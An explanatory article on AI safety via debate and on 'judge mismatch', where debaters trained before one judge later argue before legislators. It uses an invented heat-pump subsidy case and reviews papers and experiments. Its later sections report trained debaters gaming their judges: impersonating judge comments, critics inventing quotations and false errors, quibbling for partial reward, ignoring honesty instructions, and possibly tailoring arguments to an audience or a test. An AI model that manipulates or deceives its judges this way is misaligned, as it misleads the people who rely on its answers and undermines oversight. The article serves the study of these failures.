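# Judge mismatch: AI debaters trained before one kind of judge and used before legislators

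## How debate training works, and what changes when legislators judge

In AI safety research, debate is a method for training AI systems on questions that the people supervising them cannot answer or check on their own. Two AI systems argue in front of a judge, the judge names a winner, and training adjusts the systems to win more often. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that telling the truth would be the winning strategy.

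Systems trained this way could also argue before people who had no part in their training. Legislators are an obvious audience, since they vote on technical questions that few of them can check and are used to hearing opposed experts. But the debaters would have learned which arguments win by training on other judges' verdicts. If legislators favour different arguments, honest arguments that won in training may no longer win. Judge mismatch is a difference between the judges in training and the judges in use that changes which arguments win. There appears to be no published test of debate-trained systems before legislators, so claims about how such debates would go are inferences from experiments with other judges and from research on legislators.

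### The debate game

Suppose a committee must vote on a subsidy for home heat pumps. The ministry expects the scheme to cost €500 million and to cut emissions by 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, which comes to €100 a tonne. The members want to know whether the subsidy will cut emissions at the stated cost, and two AI advisers argue the point before them. (The case and its figures are invented.) The game that Irving and colleagues describe then has five steps:

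1. Both debaters receive the question, *q*.
2. Each states an answer, *a*₀ and *a*₁. Here one adviser answers yes and the other no.
3. They take turns making short statements, *s*₀, *s*₁ and so on, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole transcript (question, answers and statements) and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to make its own victory as probable as possible.

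The adviser who answered yes is the proposer, the debater who gives an answer. The other is the critic, who attacks it. The critic might first argue that two buyers in five would have bought a heat pump without the grant, so the scheme itself cuts only 3 million tonnes and the true price is about €167 a tonne. The proposer replies that the two-in-five figure comes from an older scheme open to every household, whereas this one covers only low-income homes. The critic must then show that the income test is easy to evade, find another flaw, or give up. The exchange ends when neither side has anything left to say that would change the judge's mind.

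If the judge picks the proposer with probability *p*, and a win counts +1 and a loss −1, the proposer's expected reward is 2*p* − 1 and the critic's is 1 − 2*p*. Truth affects these rewards only through *p*. Irving and colleagues considered paying both debaters extra for honesty but rejected the idea because nobody has a definition of honesty to build into the reward, and because two debaters with a shared interest could agree on consistent falsehoods. Reinforcement learning has the debaters try different behaviors and strengthens those that earned reward, so they learn to argue in ways that win the judge's verdict.

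The rules allow debaters to play honestly, arguing only for what their best evidence supports and conceding or qualifying where it does not. Debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Irving and colleagues also want judges to reward a debater that admits ignorance, if it can defend the admission against attack. A proposer whose evidence supports anything from €100 to €170 a tonne could give that range and still win. If a committee appoints one adviser to argue for the subsidy and one to argue against it, the advisers lose some of this freedom, because one of them may have to defend the answer with the weaker evidence.

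Researchers find out what the opponent contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and nobody replies. In the example, the committee would hear only the proposer.

### Why a lie should lose

Debate training rests on the hope that, as Irving and colleagues put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A false cost estimate needs support from further statements, some of them also false, and the critic can pick whichever is easiest to expose. Under the rules Irving and colleagues intend, one exposed flaw is enough to defeat an argument, even when the debater made several other points. They concede that human judges may find this rule unnatural and go on believing a moving argument after the critic has refuted a weaker one made alongside it.

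If the claim is true, they expect both debaters to tell the truth as convincingly as they can at equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing its strategy alone. They consider it an empirical question whether the claim is true in a given setting.

The second part of the rationale is that a full argument can be too long to check. A complete case for the €100 figure might involve hundreds of smaller claims about take-up, electricity prices and the lifetime of a heat pump, more than any committee could go through. A debate follows a single path through this tree of claims, and the debaters choose the path because they can identify the other side's weakest points. If a strong critic attacks the point that looks most vulnerable and fails, the judge has some evidence that the points the critic passed over are sound too. Irving and colleagues compare this with an amateur watching two professionals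 play Go. The amateur cannot evaluate the moves but can count the final score, and the winner of even one game is probably the better player.

They make the idea precise with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They model the judge as a procedure *H* that runs in polynomial time, which roughly means that the number of steps it takes grows at a manageable rate with the size of the question.

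- Alone, the judge computes *H*(*q*) and can settle the problems in the class P.
- With one adviser who supplies evidence *x*, the question becomes whether ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*), that is, whether some evidence exists that the judge would accept. This gives the class NP, the problems whose answers are easy to check once somebody has produced them.
- With a critic who replies *y*, it becomes ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*). The proposer wins only with evidence that survives every possible reply, and the reach of the procedure grows again.
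- If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, optimal play covers PSPACE, every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

So in principle, a limited judge could supervise debaters far more capable than itself. Irving and colleagues present this only as an analogy and do not expect practical learning systems to come close to it. Their proof also lets them choose a suitable *H* for each problem, and their *H* makes no mistakes. A legislative committee can't be chosen to suit each problem, because its members are elected by voters.

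Their one machine experiment used MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each image. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. Given six random pixels, the judge identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. In these debates, both sides had to declare their digit in advance. When the dishonest debater could change its digit during the debate, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the six-pixel games.

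The result supports the central claim, but the setting was favourable because neither debater could falsify a pixel. Irving and colleagues treat this as a general condition, arguing that debate works only if the evidence debaters reveal cannot itself be a lie. Two advisers arguing over a subsidy would need something equivalent, such as a set of official documents that both can quote and neither can alter. Some lies also succeeded more often than others, probably because of what the judge could see. Passing off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9, was particularly easy. The rules let debaters show only the inked parts of a picture, so an honest player could not point to a gap where an 8 would have ink.

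### Who judges during training

A training judge is the person or model whose verdicts supply the reward. Reinforcement learning needs many verdicts, because each debate yields only one and the systems improve in small steps. Irving and colleagues expected human time to run short, so they suggested training a model to predict what human judges would decide and having it judge most of the debates. They reasoned that this model would not need to be as capable as the debaters if judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's post announcing the work, also says the eventual judges could be humans or models trained on a small number of human judgements.

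Later researchers have mostly used crowdworkers, other paid non-experts, and language models weaker than the debaters as judges. Cost and speed explain much of this. A language model returns a verdict in seconds, and a paid reader can work through a batch of transcripts in an afternoon. Weak judges also suit the research because the method is meant for judges who know less than the debaters. These judges can be told how to decide. Irving and colleagues' sample wording awards the win to the debater "who said the most useful true thing", but such an instruction would not bind a legislator.

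### Training signal or live debate

In the original proposal, debate is part of training. Irving and colleagues note that once the system is in use, it is enough to stop after the second step, when the debater has stated its answer. The committee would then ask one debate-trained adviser what the subsidy will cost per tonne, receive a figure, and hear no argument. Its members would judge nothing, and the honesty of the figure would depend on what the training judges had rewarded. In its post on the method, OpenAI likewise describes debate as "a way to get a training signal for complex goals", and adds that the method does not try to solve distributional shift, the problem that a system may behave differently when conditions in use differ from those in training.

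The same systems can also be used in a live debate, where the two advisers argue in front of the committee and its members reach the verdict. Each member is then a deployment judge, a person who hears the debate when the system is in use. The AI researcher Sam Bowman describes a similar plan in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. In his plan, a human moderates a debate between AI systems, using the models as tools to understand why an answer is correct, and comes to rely on the answer because of that understanding.

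Live debate has an advantage over giving legislators only an answer, because a critic is present when they decide and can attack a bad figure that training failed to prevent. But it also creates a mismatch, because the debaters learned their habits from a different judge. The 2018 equilibrium argument concerns debaters who have adapted to the judge that decides their case.

### How legislators use AI now

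Legislators already use a good deal of AI-written text in their work. In September 2026 The Economist's *AI-written speeches are taking over politics* estimated that AI drafts one in ten words spoken in British parliamentary debates, up from almost none in 2024. The rate was about three times as high among Australian and Canadian members, and the United States Senate and the New Zealand House had the lowest rates in the sample. These figures come from Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, rather than from legislators' own admissions. Pangram's makers claim a false-positive rate of one in 24,000, and the program flags very few speeches from before ChatGPT appeared, which is some evidence that false alarms are rare. The most common response from the heaviest users was surprise and denial.

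Written proposals show a similar pattern. Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* also relies on a detector, which flagged AI-assisted passages in almost a tenth of some 3,000 motions from the Swedish parliament's last session. None of the motions disclosed the use of AI. Edinburgh Napier University's *Calls for greater transparency* (2026), which covers the same research, describes the same lack of disclosure at Westminster.

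In November 2026 the European Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, warned members against relying too heavily on AI in their decisions, the Italian news agency AGI reported in *Metsola mette in guardia gli eurodeputati* (2026), citing Politico. She told them that drafting an amendment with AI is no substitute for working through it with a colleague. The secretary-general, Alessandro Chiocchetti, outlined planned guidelines that call for disclosing the use of AI, keeping sensitive material out of public tools, and checking everything before it leaves the office. TechCentral.ie, also drawing on Politico, adds that staff have had to disclose their use of AI since 2024 but that members do not have to do so for speeches or amendments, and that requiring it may mean changing the Parliament's Rules of Procedure.

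Chiocchetti also described a member who asked an AI tool for legal advice and received a wrong answer, which the Parliament's lawyers needed two days to disprove. The case resembles consultancy, in which one system gives an answer and has no opponent, and it shows how long refutation can take when people have to supply it afterwards. In a live debate, the critic would refute the answer immediately, but it is much less clear whether members could follow a refutation that took lawyers two days to assemble.

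These accounts describe drafting, research and advice from a single system, not two AI advisers arguing before a committee. The closest is an Irish member of the European Parliament's draft guidelines, which would let colleagues use AI to suggest counterarguments to political points, part of a critic's job, according to The Irish Times' *Fianna Fáil MEP proposes AI guidelines restricting use in speeches and policy* (2026). A live debate would also have to satisfy the wider Parliament. Its members voted 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a resolution that welcomes AI as a support for evidence-based policymaking but opposes letting it replace human political responsibility, as The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* reports. Having two AI advisers argue while the members decide might be compatible with that resolution, though Chiocchetti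 feared handing political debate over to a chatbot.

### What is different about a legislator

Committee members hearing the two advisers on the heat-pump subsidy would differ from the usual training judges in their prior beliefs, their available time and their stake in the outcome.

A judge's prior is the probability they give a claim before hearing the debate, and a legislator who has campaigned on energy bills for ten years will often start with one far from 50%. Legislators may also have only a few minutes for the debate between other business, while researchers can give a training judge time to read the whole transcript. Finally, a legislator who says the critic was right about the €167 may have to vote against their party or explain the vote to constituents, while a crowdworker loses nothing by reaching the same conclusion.

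## Why honesty before one judge does not guarantee honesty before another

### The payoff is one judge's verdict

A debater's expected reward is 2*p* − 1, where *p* is its chance of winning before a particular judge. If *J*(*t*) is the probability that judge *J* gives the proposer the win after reading transcript *t*, then honest play is the proposer's best strategy before *J* when no other way of arguing produces transcripts with a higher average *J*(*t*). Honest play can therefore be the best strategy before one judge and a losing one before another who makes different errors.

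In the heat-pump subsidy example, suppose the proposer's evidence supports anything from €100 to €170 a tonne. A training judge might pick the proposer 60% of the time when it states the range and 45% of the time when it claims a flat €100. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, the expected reward is 0.20 for the honest answer and −0.10 for the overclaim, so training strengthens the honest answer. A committee member who sees a range as evasive might pick the proposer 40% of the time for the range and 55% for the flat figure. The expected rewards are then −0.20 and 0.10, which favors the overclaim even though the evidence is the same. A good critic can reduce the overclaim's advantage by explaining what is wrong with the flat figure, but some judges will still prefer it.

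Better rules do not remove this dependence on the judge. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) designed a form of debate in which honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. The proposer breaks its claim into smaller claims and states which are true. The proposer loses if the critic shows that changing very few of these answers would flip the conclusion. Otherwise, the critic picks one smaller claim for the next round. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge rules on a claim small enough to check directly.

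Li and colleagues' theorem guarantees honesty relative to one fixed judge. Suppose the case for the subsidy rests on whether most of 99 studies of similar schemes found a saving, and the proposer counts 66 that did. If the conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 must be wrong, so a critic who picks one at random has about a one in four chance of picking a false one. Repeating the debate many times makes a lie unlikely to survive. But Li and colleagues define the correct answer to each of the smallest claims, such as whether a given study found a saving, as the answer the human judge gives, so a different judge would change which answers count as correct.

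How much a disagreement between legislators and the training judge matters depends on the argument. Legislators would have to differ from the judge on 17 of the 66 studies to reverse the conclusion. A cost estimate is easier to overturn, because the take-up figure, the lifetime of the pumps and the electricity mix may all have to be right, and legislators need only differ from the judge on one of them.

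Li and colleagues also prove that asking a few questions cannot rule out a reversal. They give a two-thirds majority a sensitivity score of 4. If an argument has three levels and every step scores at least 4, there is a second judge whose answers lead to the opposite conclusion. Yet if a checker asks only six questions, swapping the judges changes the checker's chance of accepting the claim by at most 6/4³, or about 9 percentage points. A few trial questions put to legislators could therefore miss the differences that reverse the outcome.

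### How much accuracy a change of judge can cost

If the debaters are fixed, so that they argue the same way whoever is listening, there is a simple limit on the damage. Let two judges read the same transcripts, each from a debate between one correct answer and one wrong one. Where the judges agree, they are right together or wrong together, and those transcripts add equally to both accuracies. Any gap must come from the transcripts on which they disagree:

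|accuracy under *J*₁ − accuracy under *J*₂| ≤ share of transcripts on which *J*₁ and *J*₂ disagree

If the training judge is right 80% of the time and legislators disagree with that judge on 5% of ordinary transcripts, legislators will be right at least 75% of the time. A loss of 5 points might be tolerable.

Trained debaters, however, produce transcripts that differ from ordinary ones, because they have learned to steer debates wherever the training judge's verdict favours them. The training judge is right on 80% of transcripts. If debaters steer 40% of debates to where the two judges disagree, legislators' accuracy could fall as low as 40%, which happens when the training judge is right on every disputed transcript and legislators are wrong on all of them. At best, legislators only match the training judge's 80%. Even if all of that judge's errors fall on disputed transcripts, legislators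 correct the 20% it got wrong but misjudge another 20% it got right.

Changing judges can do harm even if the debaters have learned no tricks. A debater trained before a patient reader may find that long, careful arguments win, and the reader may be right to reward them. Legislators who cannot follow such arguments would then reject correct conclusions. If the debaters have instead learned to exploit the training judge's mistakes, legislators who see through the exploit would judge those debates better than the training judge did. Legislators who share the weakness would judge them equally badly, and the bound would not reveal the problem because the two judges agree.

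There is some reason to expect different judges to share weaknesses. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that training on human approval concentrates a system's remaining errors among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The paper is about AI-written safety research and does not measure this effect, but the argument applies to any debater that learns from judges' verdicts.

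Judges can respond differently to debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports experiments that used questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. In one condition, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as judge from 84.85% to 90.40%. It lowered the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 from 85.26% to 78.95%, though the drop fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .068). The two models were almost equally accurate before debate but differed by more than 11 points after it. If both read the same transcripts, they disagreed on at least 11% of them. The same calculation would work for legislators if they judged transcripts from the trained debaters rather than from ordinary discussions.

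### When nobody knows where the judge is wrong

Geoffrey Irving, who led the 2018 proposal, later tried to make the rules account for judge error. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), he treats the human judge as a function that takes a question and returns an answer. He assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones.

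His change to the rules favours the critic. The critic chooses a set of questions, making up at most a fraction ε of all questions, and can replace the judge's answer to any of them with whatever it likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the proposer can win only with an argument that would survive errors on any such set. A case for the €100 figure that depends entirely on the income test would lose, because the critic could overrule the judge on that test. A case with several separate lines of support might survive. Some true claims also lose, because only one good argument supports them.

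The value of ε depends on which questions it is measured on. Irving separates the natural distribution, the questions people normally receive, from the induced distribution, the questions that trained debaters end up putting to the judge. Suppose a committee normally faces 10,000 possible questions about energy policy and its members would get 100 of them wrong, so that ε is 1%. If the debaters learn to reduce every dispute to one of those 100 questions, the members' error rate on the induced questions is 100%, even though their knowledge has not changed.

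Developers can always observe the induced questions by running the trained debaters, but they may not know the natural distribution at all. If they do know it, Irving sketches a way to enforce the limit. A frozen copy of the critic outputs, for each question, whether it would overrule the judge, and the organisers check on a sample of natural questions that it would do so rarely enough. Irving cautions that the frozen copy would need to have worked out a great deal in advance, and he does not yet know how to avoid this. He is also unsure how much of the result holds when the debaters have limited computing power, as real ones do.

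Changing the judge changes both the errors the judge makes and the questions the judge faces. If two judges are each wrong on at most 1% of the same natural yes-or-no questions, they can disagree on at most 2% of them, because at least one must be wrong wherever they disagree. This limit does not apply to induced questions, which arise from how the debaters argue. For example, debaters might have learned to end debates on points about statistical method that a training judge handles well and most legislators do not.

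Wei Dai, commenting on the post, asked how anyone could verify ε by experiment when many important questions have no known answer to compare with the judge's. He also worried that the critic might have too much power. The questions that bear on any one dispute are a tiny share of all possible questions, so a critic that chooses which answers to overrule after hearing the topic might be able to overrule all the relevant ones.

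Irving answered the question about ε with two suggestions. Sometimes a larger team with more expertise and time can produce better answers than the judge, and comparing the two sets of answers gives some idea of the error rate. This requires knowing the distribution of questions, which he concedes is hard. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it a little, though he admits this "isn't amazing".

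A parliament could try the first suggestion on factual matters by having its research service spend a month on a sample of energy questions and count how often members' quick verdicts hold up. Tuning ε for usefulness is a much weaker method, because it finds how much protection a developer can add while keeping the system useful, not how often judges make mistakes. In another comment, Roger Dearnaley objected that a single error rate is too crude. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed, stressed or manipulated, and manipulation tends to push their mistakes in a predictable direction. On that view, a legislator's ε could be higher in a late sitting than in the morning.

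### The safety case and its judge

Irving was trying to repair a weak point in a longer argument from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body where he works. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to establish before relying on a debate-trained system. A safety case uses evidence to argue, step by step, that people can safely rely on a system in a particular setting. Theirs makes four claims:

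1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium.
2. At that equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in no more than a small fraction of cases.
3. Online training, which continues while the system is in use, keeps the error rate below a set limit.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The second claim requires what Buhl and colleagues call good human input, meaning that the judges, or the models that simulate them, reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions being debated. Random mistakes should average out over training, but systematic ones teach the debaters that certain false claims win. *Confirmation Bias*, by Recchia and colleagues, gives an example of a systematic mistake in which participants became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

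Buhl and colleagues would use trial debates to look for systematic error, and in fields such as mathematics they could compare the verdicts with known answers. They warn that good results there may not carry over to fields without them. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish, and they do not think the overall argument is strong with current techniques.

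They also chose an easier setting. Their system does AI research inside a company, and they exclude questions that involve value judgements, partly because they expect less systematic bias in the remaining questions. A committee can ask its advisers a factual question, such as whether €500 million will buy a cut of 5 million tonnes. But its members also have to vote on whether the money would be better spent on something else, and their view on that may well influence their answer to the factual question.

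For a live debate before legislators, the first claim could still hold, since it concerns only training. The second would hold for the training judge. The third assumes that the debaters keep learning in use from the same kind of reward as in training. It therefore gives no assurance if training stops at deployment, and if legislators' verdicts become the reward, the debaters are learning from a new judge. The fourth is hard to defend for a large vote, because Buhl and colleagues rely on a low-stakes setting, where a few decisions can do only a little damage, whereas a single vote on the subsidy commits €500 million.

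A commenter on UK AISI's online version of the safety case doubted that very capable debaters would settle on explaining difficult truths, and expected a "manipulation tug-of-war on the judge" instead. A respondent was uncertain but argued that honesty has a better chance when one exposed flaw can lose the debate. Legislators are free to ignore that rule when they judge a debate.

Irving's more cautious remedy in the same discussion was to look for rules that make the system report uncertainty when a debate raises questions too unlike those people usually answer correctly. Two advisers who told the committee that they could not settle the cost question would be less useful, but they would not be exploiting its members' blind spots. Irving accepts that if the system reported uncertainty too often, the method could not compete with less cautious ones.

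Bowkis and colleagues also point out that existing protocols assume one person can judge each small question clearly and correctly. On hard questions, experts disagree even after the problem is broken into parts. A committee has many members and no agreed way to decide which of them is right about, for example, the lifetime of a heat pump.

### Three ways trained debaters could behave

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish two conditions that must still hold when a system moves from training to use. The task it trained on must still match the task people care about, and the system must still perform as it did in training. In debate, this means that winning must still go together with honesty, and the debaters must still argue as they learned to. Judge mismatch can break the first condition even if the debaters' behaviour stays exactly the same.

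A proposer whose honesty holds across judges gives the €100 to €170 range to anyone who asks, and concedes the critic's point about buyers who needed no grant if the evidence supports it. It may lose more often before legislators, but it does not change its claims to avoid losing.

The proposer keeps the habits it learned from its training judge when it argues before a different one. It has learned that it wins by stating a figure without qualification and quoting an official document, so it argues that way before everyone. Some of these habits may look like honesty, because the training judge rewarded honest arguments on most questions.

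A proposer with an audience-conditional policy has learned to work out what sort of judge it faces and argue accordingly. It might give the range to a legislator who seems to value caution and the flat €100 to one who has campaigned for the subsidy.

How often legislators reach the correct verdict cannot distinguish these outcomes, because an honest debater can lose to a biased judge and a dishonest one can be arguing for the right answer. It would be more informative to change the judge in one experiment and the evidence in another, and see how the debaters' arguments change.

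| Outcome | Same evidence, different judge | Different evidence, same judge |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty across judges | Claims and concessions stay the same | Claims follow the evidence |
| Persistent habits | Claims and concessions stay the same | Claims follow what the training judge rewarded, even against the evidence |
| Audience-conditional policy | Claims or concessions change | The result depends on which judge the debater thinks it faces |

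Researchers could change the judge by giving the debaters the same documents about the subsidy in each run and varying only the audience they are told about: a paid reader, a member of the governing party, or an opposition energy spokesperson. Dropping the €170 end of the range would count as a change in the debaters' claims, but using shorter sentences for a busy member would not. If the claims stay the same, the researchers could then alter the documents to clearly support €167 and see whether the proposer gives up the €100 figure. They should include questions where they know the training judge preferred a wrong answer, because honest debaters and debaters that keep habits from training behave alike wherever that judge was right.

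The disagreement bound applies directly to debaters whose arguments do not depend on the judge. A debater that adapts its arguments to its audience produces different transcripts for legislators, so a disagreement rate measured on training transcripts could badly underestimate the loss.

Checking for false claims is also not enough, because even when a debate leads to the correct verdict, the debaters can still choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*). Using a mathematical model of debate with cross-examination, Holland, Zhu and Xue show that a debater can slant its reports slightly to convey information the judge did not ask for, with little effect on its chance of winning. The amount conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A proposer could tell one party only about lower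 heating bills and another only about lower gas imports, with every statement true and both parties correctly informed of the cost. Researchers comparing transcripts would therefore have to record what the debaters left out for each audience as well as what they asserted.

A debater that can infer its audience might also recognise a test. If it made identical arguments to three invented audiences, that would be some evidence that its arguments do not depend on its audience, but weaker evidence than if it did so before real legislators about to vote. Buhl and colleagues want methods for finding "bad contexts", circumstances in which a model would answer differently than it does elsewhere, but they do not yet have a reliable one.

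## What debaters learn from a weak training judge

If debaters keep the habits that won in training, a committee needs to know what those habits are. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest evidence, from an experiment at Google DeepMind. A language model debated mathematics problems with known answers, so the researchers could check whether the winning side was right. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the verdicts. Here, reward hacking means judge exploitation, or winning through the judge's errors.

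### Debating problems with known answers

One model, roughly comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both proposer and critic under different prompts. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed the same throughout training. Working alone, the judge solved about two thirds of the problems. The debaters started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

In each debate, the proposer wrote a solution ending in a final answer, and the critic replied in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge then gave eight verdicts on whether the final answer was correct. The proposer's reward, *r*, was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic received 1 − *r*. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the proposer, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The rewards did not depend on the known answers.

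The researchers compared debate with two other training methods. In the first, the proposer had no opponent and the judge ruled on its solution alone, which amounts to consultancy in which the proposer chooses its own answer. In the second, an answer checker replaced the judge, so the proposer earned a reward only when its answer was correct. The researchers trained on half the problems and tested on the rest.

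| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no opponent | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without an opponent and training on the known answers. The gain was about 2 percentage points, based on four training runs with a critic, three without, and one with the known answers. The researchers put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but concede this is overconfident because they counted repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

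They give more weight to what happened after the peak. Without an opponent, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy levelled off and stayed near its best. On questions with no known answers, developers can't tell when accuracy peaks, so they can't stop training at that point. Judging by the 2 points alone therefore undervalues a method that holds its accuracy.

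The judge's reliability followed the same pattern. Kenton and colleagues measured it with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 when every verdict is right and around 0 when the verdicts have nothing to do with correctness. If the judge accepts TP correct answers and FP wrong ones, and rejects TN wrong answers and FN correct ones, then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

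A judge that accepts nearly every answer can still have high accuracy. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 74 of those and 21 of the 25 wrong ones. It is right 78% of the time, but its MCC is only about 0.29. In the experiment, the judge's MCC fell steadily when the proposer had no opponent and held up for much longer under debate.

When trained without an opponent, the proposer learned to add text to its solutions that posed as comments from the judge or a critic. About 90% of solutions contained such text by the time training was 30% complete. The proposer also wrote with unearned authority and sometimes declared the problem itself flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Proposers trained against a critic did not learn this impersonation, though they still took shortcuts and occasionally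 called a problem flawed.

### What the critic learned

The critic's habits were less reassuring. In front of the standard judge, it often pointed to steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. It frequently conceded that a solution was correct early in training, but rarely did so by the end.

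The reward explains the change. Suppose the proposer on the heat-pump committee has given a sound cost range and the critic can find nothing wrong with it. If the critic says so, all eight verdicts go to the proposer and the critic earns nothing. If it quibbles over what counts as a tonne saved and sways one verdict in eight, it earns 0.125. Training therefore reinforces quibbling. In the experiment, quibbles earned such fractions but seldom won a majority, yet on an evenly divided committee, a tactic that sways one member in eight could decide the vote.

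Telling the critic to be honest did not help. In most runs, Kenton and colleagues told the critic that it was an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth, that it should confirm correct solutions, and that misleading the judge would be a failure of its role. They also tried a prompt requesting the strongest possible evidence against the proposer, and found that critics trained under the two prompts ended up behaving the same way. A committee could give its critic similar instructions, but the critic would already have learned to win by disregarding them.

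The researchers also weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its written assessment to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge was easily swayed, and the critic relied mostly on bluffs. It made up quotations from the proposer's solution and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question, using bold type and capitals for emphasis. The critic's valid objections were nearly all about copying mistakes.

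A rebuttal from the proposer made this judge more reliable and brought the proposer's accuracy close to what debate had achieved with the standard judge. But the proposer used its extra turn to respond as the critic had, with capitals and accusations, and neither side's later turns became more honest.

These results all depended on word limits. In preliminary runs without them, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that exploiting the judge is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. They also acknowledge that a critic limited to 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error. In the heat-pump debate, a critic could state its two-in-five figure in that space but would struggle to show why a figure from an older scheme should apply to the new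 one.

The critic may have bluffed because it could not tell good solutions from bad. To test whether critics could learn to do this, the researchers trained new ones on the known answers, against a fixed proposer. Critics rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do so reasonably well. Critics rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge changed its verdict too rarely or too erratically. Because these were different critics, the results do not prove that the bluffing critic could tell good solutions from bad. But they suggest that this ability alone would not have made it honest, since critics were slow to learn to persuade this judge of the truth.

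### The discarded critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post that shares its title with the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton write that if the critic lies, that "would still be considered the correct operation of the debate protocol". They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. As in the original proposal, they keep only the proposer's first answer once their system is in use, and discard the critic and any later turns.

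In one run with a weakened judge, researchers told both debaters to mislead. The critic began with vague quibbles and later invented errors, and the judge became less reliable. But the proposer came to ignore its instructions and solve problems correctly, reaching about the same peak accuracy as in an ordinary debate with that judge.

Suppose a judge would accept 90% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones without the critic's lies, but only 60% and 20% with them. A correct answer still earns the proposer 0.40 more on average than a wrong one, so the incentive to be right is unchanged. That may be all that matters for training, but a committee that decided the same way would reject 40% of correct answers instead of 10%.

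A live debate before legislators would bring back the discarded critic and give it half of the argument. The method's developers have warned people not to expect the critic to be honest. They also do not claim that the proposer's rebuttals, which they discard too, are honest.

Training is meant to improve the proposer's first answer, but even for that answer the evidence covers less than a committee would want. Kenton and colleagues scored only the final answer, so a correct result reached by faulty reasoning received full credit. In the heat-pump case, their findings would give some support to the figure in euros per tonne but none to the explanation, which legislators also need because they have to defend their votes.

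There is still a case for letting legislators hear an aggressive critic. In the main experiment, the judge that heard exaggerated objections stayed fairly reliable, while the judge that heard no objections became steadily worse. But the first judge had unusual help. It was instructed to ignore persuasive language and warned that the critic would look for flaws even in a correct solution, and it worked through the mathematics step by step. Legislators may well discount what an advocate says, as they do with lobbyists, but few could rework the emissions model behind a cost estimate.

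Brown-Cohen and Kenton had hoped the critic would raise forceful but substantive objections. They found that the transcripts also included "silly, surface level attempts to convince the judge". They want to reduce such attempts in later work, partly because the word limits that curb them could also keep out good objections.

They also allow for some live debate. A developer could first train models by debate, then occasionally run a full debate while the models are in use to catch undesirable behaviour. In their plan, people write the rules and audit the results, while a model judges the debates.

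### Whether the critic has to be trained

If a critic learns bad habits from its judge, a committee might prefer a critic that has never trained on any judge's verdicts. The experiments give conflicting results on what the committee would lose by making that choice.

Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment with a similar design, in which the critic exploited the judge more as training went on. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, and argued over competition mathematics before the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Each training step used 512 debates, but the published curves come from a single random seed. The proposer's accuracy rose, and it rose further with the weak judge than without an opponent, but the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

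The critic in that experiment had learned to condemn every solution harshly. When it had two turns, it agreed with the proposer in the first and attacked in the second, after the proposer's last turn. A stronger judge slowed the decline but did not prevent it. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy, leaving the debaters little to learn about mathematics. The outcomes differed even though the task and general method were the same, which shows that much depends on the details of the game.

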